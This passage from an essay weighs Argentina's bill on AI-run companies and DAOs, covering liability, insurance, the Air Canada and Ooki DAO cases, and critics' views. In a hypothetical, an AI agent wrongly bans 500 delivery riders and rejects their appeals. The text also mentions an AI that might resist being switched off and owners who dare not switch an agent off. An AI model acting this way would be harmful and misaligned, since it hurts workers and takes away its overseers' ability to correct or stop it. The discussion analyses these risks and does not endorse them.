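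The first step is not enough on its own, because a bakery company has no body or feelings either, yet it is a legal person. The Church has relied on such persons for centuries. In canon law a diocese or a parish is a juridic person that can own buildings, and it would lose that status if legal personality required feelings. Historians often credit Pope Innocent IV with developing the idea of such persons in the thirteenth century. He held that nobody could excommunicate a corporation, since it was a person only by legal fiction and had no soul.

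Leo's defenders can answer that a company is a way for people to act together. When a parish sells a field, a priest or bishop made that decision, and parishioners can complain to him. An AI-run company might cause harm through a decision that no human made or even noticed. This difference is real, but it concerns how the company makes decisions rather than whether it is a legal person.

Some evidence supports the third step. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for people travelling to a funeral. When he claimed the money, the airline argued, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. A company willing to argue this without any support in law would also argue it if a statute supported it.

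An American case illustrates the fourth step. In 2022 a financial regulator sued Ooki DAO, which ran an illegal trading platform. The DAO had no office or director, so the regulator delivered the lawsuit through a help chat box and an online forum. Nobody came to court to defend it, and in 2023 a judge ordered it to pay about 640,000 dollars. The regulator had the time and staff to pursue such a defendant, but a delivery rider who had lost a week's pay would probably have given up. The Argentine bill would help by requiring DAOs formed under it to register a human representative.

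Leo's objection is therefore mostly to the lack of liability. If an automated company had to carry enough insurance to pay every victim in full, and a named manager had to hear complaints and reverse mistakes, its victims would be better off than those of many ordinary companies today, even though the company would still be a legal person. Denying legal personhood to every AI system would not help the customer under the shelf.

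The part about rights concerns more than liability. An AI system with rights could hold property against human claims or resist being switched off. Some philosophers think that a future system could have experiences and would then deserve protection. Leo denies this in the first step of his argument. The bill gives AI no such rights, so this dispute does not affect it.

Leo said people must never delegate decisions that affect human life, liberty or the use of force, and that these must stay under "effective, informed and responsible" human supervision. Supervision requires less than having a person make each decision, and article 102 already calls for managers to supervise. But the articles on automated companies do not exclude any line of business, so a private security firm could in principle be one, subject to the licensing rules for its trade. Leo's principle would require much more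 supervision of that firm than one manager working from a laptop. His list does not include decisions to cut off a worker's income, although at the UCA he called the loss of work a grave wound to dignity.

### Five hundred riders

Suppose an automated delivery company in Rosario uses an AI agent to detect fraud. A faulty update shifts the riders' recorded locations, and the agent wrongly flags 500 of them for faking deliveries. It closes their accounts and rejects their appeals. The mistake lasts 30 days. Each rider would have earned 20 dollars a day, so each loses 600 dollars and together they lose 300,000. The company has 20,000 dollars, and its human manager has 60,000 in savings. Over two years, the company has paid 200,000 in profits to its only owner, a holding company.

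The labour law of February 2026 treats the riders as independent, so they claim lost earnings rather than severance. A claim for 600 dollars is too small for most lawyers, so the riders would have to sue together.

**Under current company law**, they collect the company's 20,000 dollars, or 40 dollars each. If they showed that the manager did her job badly, they could also collect her savings, raising the payment to 160 dollars each. They could also ask the court to hold the owner personally liable, arguing that the owner used the company to frustrate other people's rights by taking out the profits and leaving it with almost no money. They might succeed, but courts do this only in exceptional cases.

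**Under the bill**, the company again pays its 20,000. The bill helps the riders by giving the manager an express duty to supervise the AI and its results, so she can't simply say that she left everything to the software. It also lets a court look past the company without proof that anyone meant to defraud the riders. But courts must use that power restrictively, and managers are required to take proper care, not to guarantee results. If the manager had tested the agent and checked its reports every week, the riders might get nothing from her. If the company were a DAO, its representative would have an even better defence if she had broken no law and followed her instructions.

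**Under a rule that the deployer (whoever puts an AI system to use) always pays**, the riders would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But the deployer in this example is the delivery company, which has only 20,000 dollars, so the rule alone would gain the riders nothing. Legislators would have to extend it to whoever controls the company, or require insurance.

| Rule | Who pays | Total collected | Per rider (loss: $600) |
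| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current law or the bill, manager not at fault | Company | $20,000 | $40 |
| Current law or the bill, manager at fault | Company and manager | $80,000 | $160 |
| Deployer always pays, company only | Company | $20,000 | $40 |
| Deployer always pays, including a controlling owner who still has the profits | Company and owner | $220,000 | $440 |
| Deployer always pays and must be insured | Insurer | $300,000 | $600 |

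Argentina already requires all car owners, rich or poor, to insure against harm to other people. If a mistake like this happened once in fifty years of operation, it would cost an insurer an average of 6,000 dollars a year, and the premium might be 9,000. A company that pays its owner 100,000 a year could afford that. Finding an insurer would be harder, because nobody yet has fifty years of data on AI agents. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

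Making owners pay could also discourage investment. Someone might refuse to put 1,000 dollars into a start-up if she could lose her house over a software fault. Legislators could limit the rule to owners who control the company, but a controlling owner can also be a shell company with no assets.

The loss depended mostly on how long the mistake lasted. If a person had read the first complaints and reopened the accounts after two days, the riders would have lost 20,000 dollars in total, which the company could have paid by itself. An insurer would have good reason to require someone in that role. This is a purely financial argument for the human oversight Leo demands, and it suggests that Bullrich's amendment should specify the manager's duties, such as answering appeals within 48 hours.

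### The case for the bill

Supporters can point out that people will use AI agents to run businesses whether or not Congress passes a law. If an agent sells goods through its owner's personal account, customers have to find out for themselves who is behind it. A registered company has a name, an address for lawsuits and at least some assets, and customers and lenders can see from the word *Automatizada* what kind of company it is. The Ooki case supports this argument, because the regulator had difficulties there due to having no registered person to sue.

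Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that Sturzenegger told the Senate there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others. He could add that software is often easier to investigate than a manager. But an AI that is as careful as a person can still do more damage, because it can repeat one mistake 500 times before anybody notices. That speed and the lack of anyone to appeal to were central to the riders' case.

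Bullrich expects automated companies to create new businesses and opportunities, and she said the amendment would keep responsibility from disappearing. Limited liability has helped people take useful risks, and a programmer in Córdoba with a good idea and no savings deserves that protection as much as a baker does. But this argument is strongest when the people at risk chose to deal with the company. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The bill lets founders choose very low capital, so a founder who expects trouble can keep little money in the company. Ordinary small companies have the same incentive, but they usually have staff who can refuse to do something dangerous or report it.

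### The critics

Experts consulted by EFE called the bill a leap into the void without precedent anywhere, and said it would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". "Without precedent" is a fairer description of the automated company than of the DAO rules, for which it is too strong. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021 and allows algorithms to manage them. "Impunity" is also an exaggeration, because the company must pay what it can and a negligent manager must pay too. But the word fits a case where the company has little money, the owner is protected, and everyone, including the manager, has followed the law. The 500 riders would then get 40 dollars each.

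In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that companies controlled by software would be especially good at crime, because nobody can imprison software and it has no reputation or comfortable life to lose. Argentina's requirement to register owners and managers partly addresses this problem, though criminals often pay other people to lend their names. The bill forbids such arrangements and makes anyone who takes part in one liable without limit, but inspectors would first have to discover them.

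Harari is the best-known critic abroad, and La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) put his photograph at the top of a round-up of expert opinion on the plan. He had explained his main worry at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, before the bill existed. Countries already treat companies as legal persons, and some do the same for rivers or temple gods. He said that humans have always made the decisions for these legal persons, but an AI can make them itself, so a legal fiction could become a real independent actor with money and lawyers.

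The government can argue that the bill keeps human owners and managers in place, at least on paper, so Harari's point depends on how much the manager actually decides. One person can't examine thousands of decisions a day, and courts have already seen companies claim human review that was little more than symbolic. Even so, the owners can dismiss the manager, change the software or close the company, which gives them more control than they would have over the independent actor Harari describes. His warning better fits a later stage, when the owners no longer understand the business well enough to risk switching the agent off.

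Abel, the editor of AgendAR, doubts that the bill has much to do with business. He thinks it mainly reflects some millionaires' and politicians' fascination with technology, but he still advises Argentines to watch it. Businesses may indeed have little demand for it, since an entrepreneur can already use AI to run a company with one director and almost no staff. If so, the bill would change little at first, and Congress would have time to add compulsory insurance and a deadline for human review before many people depend on automated companies for their income.
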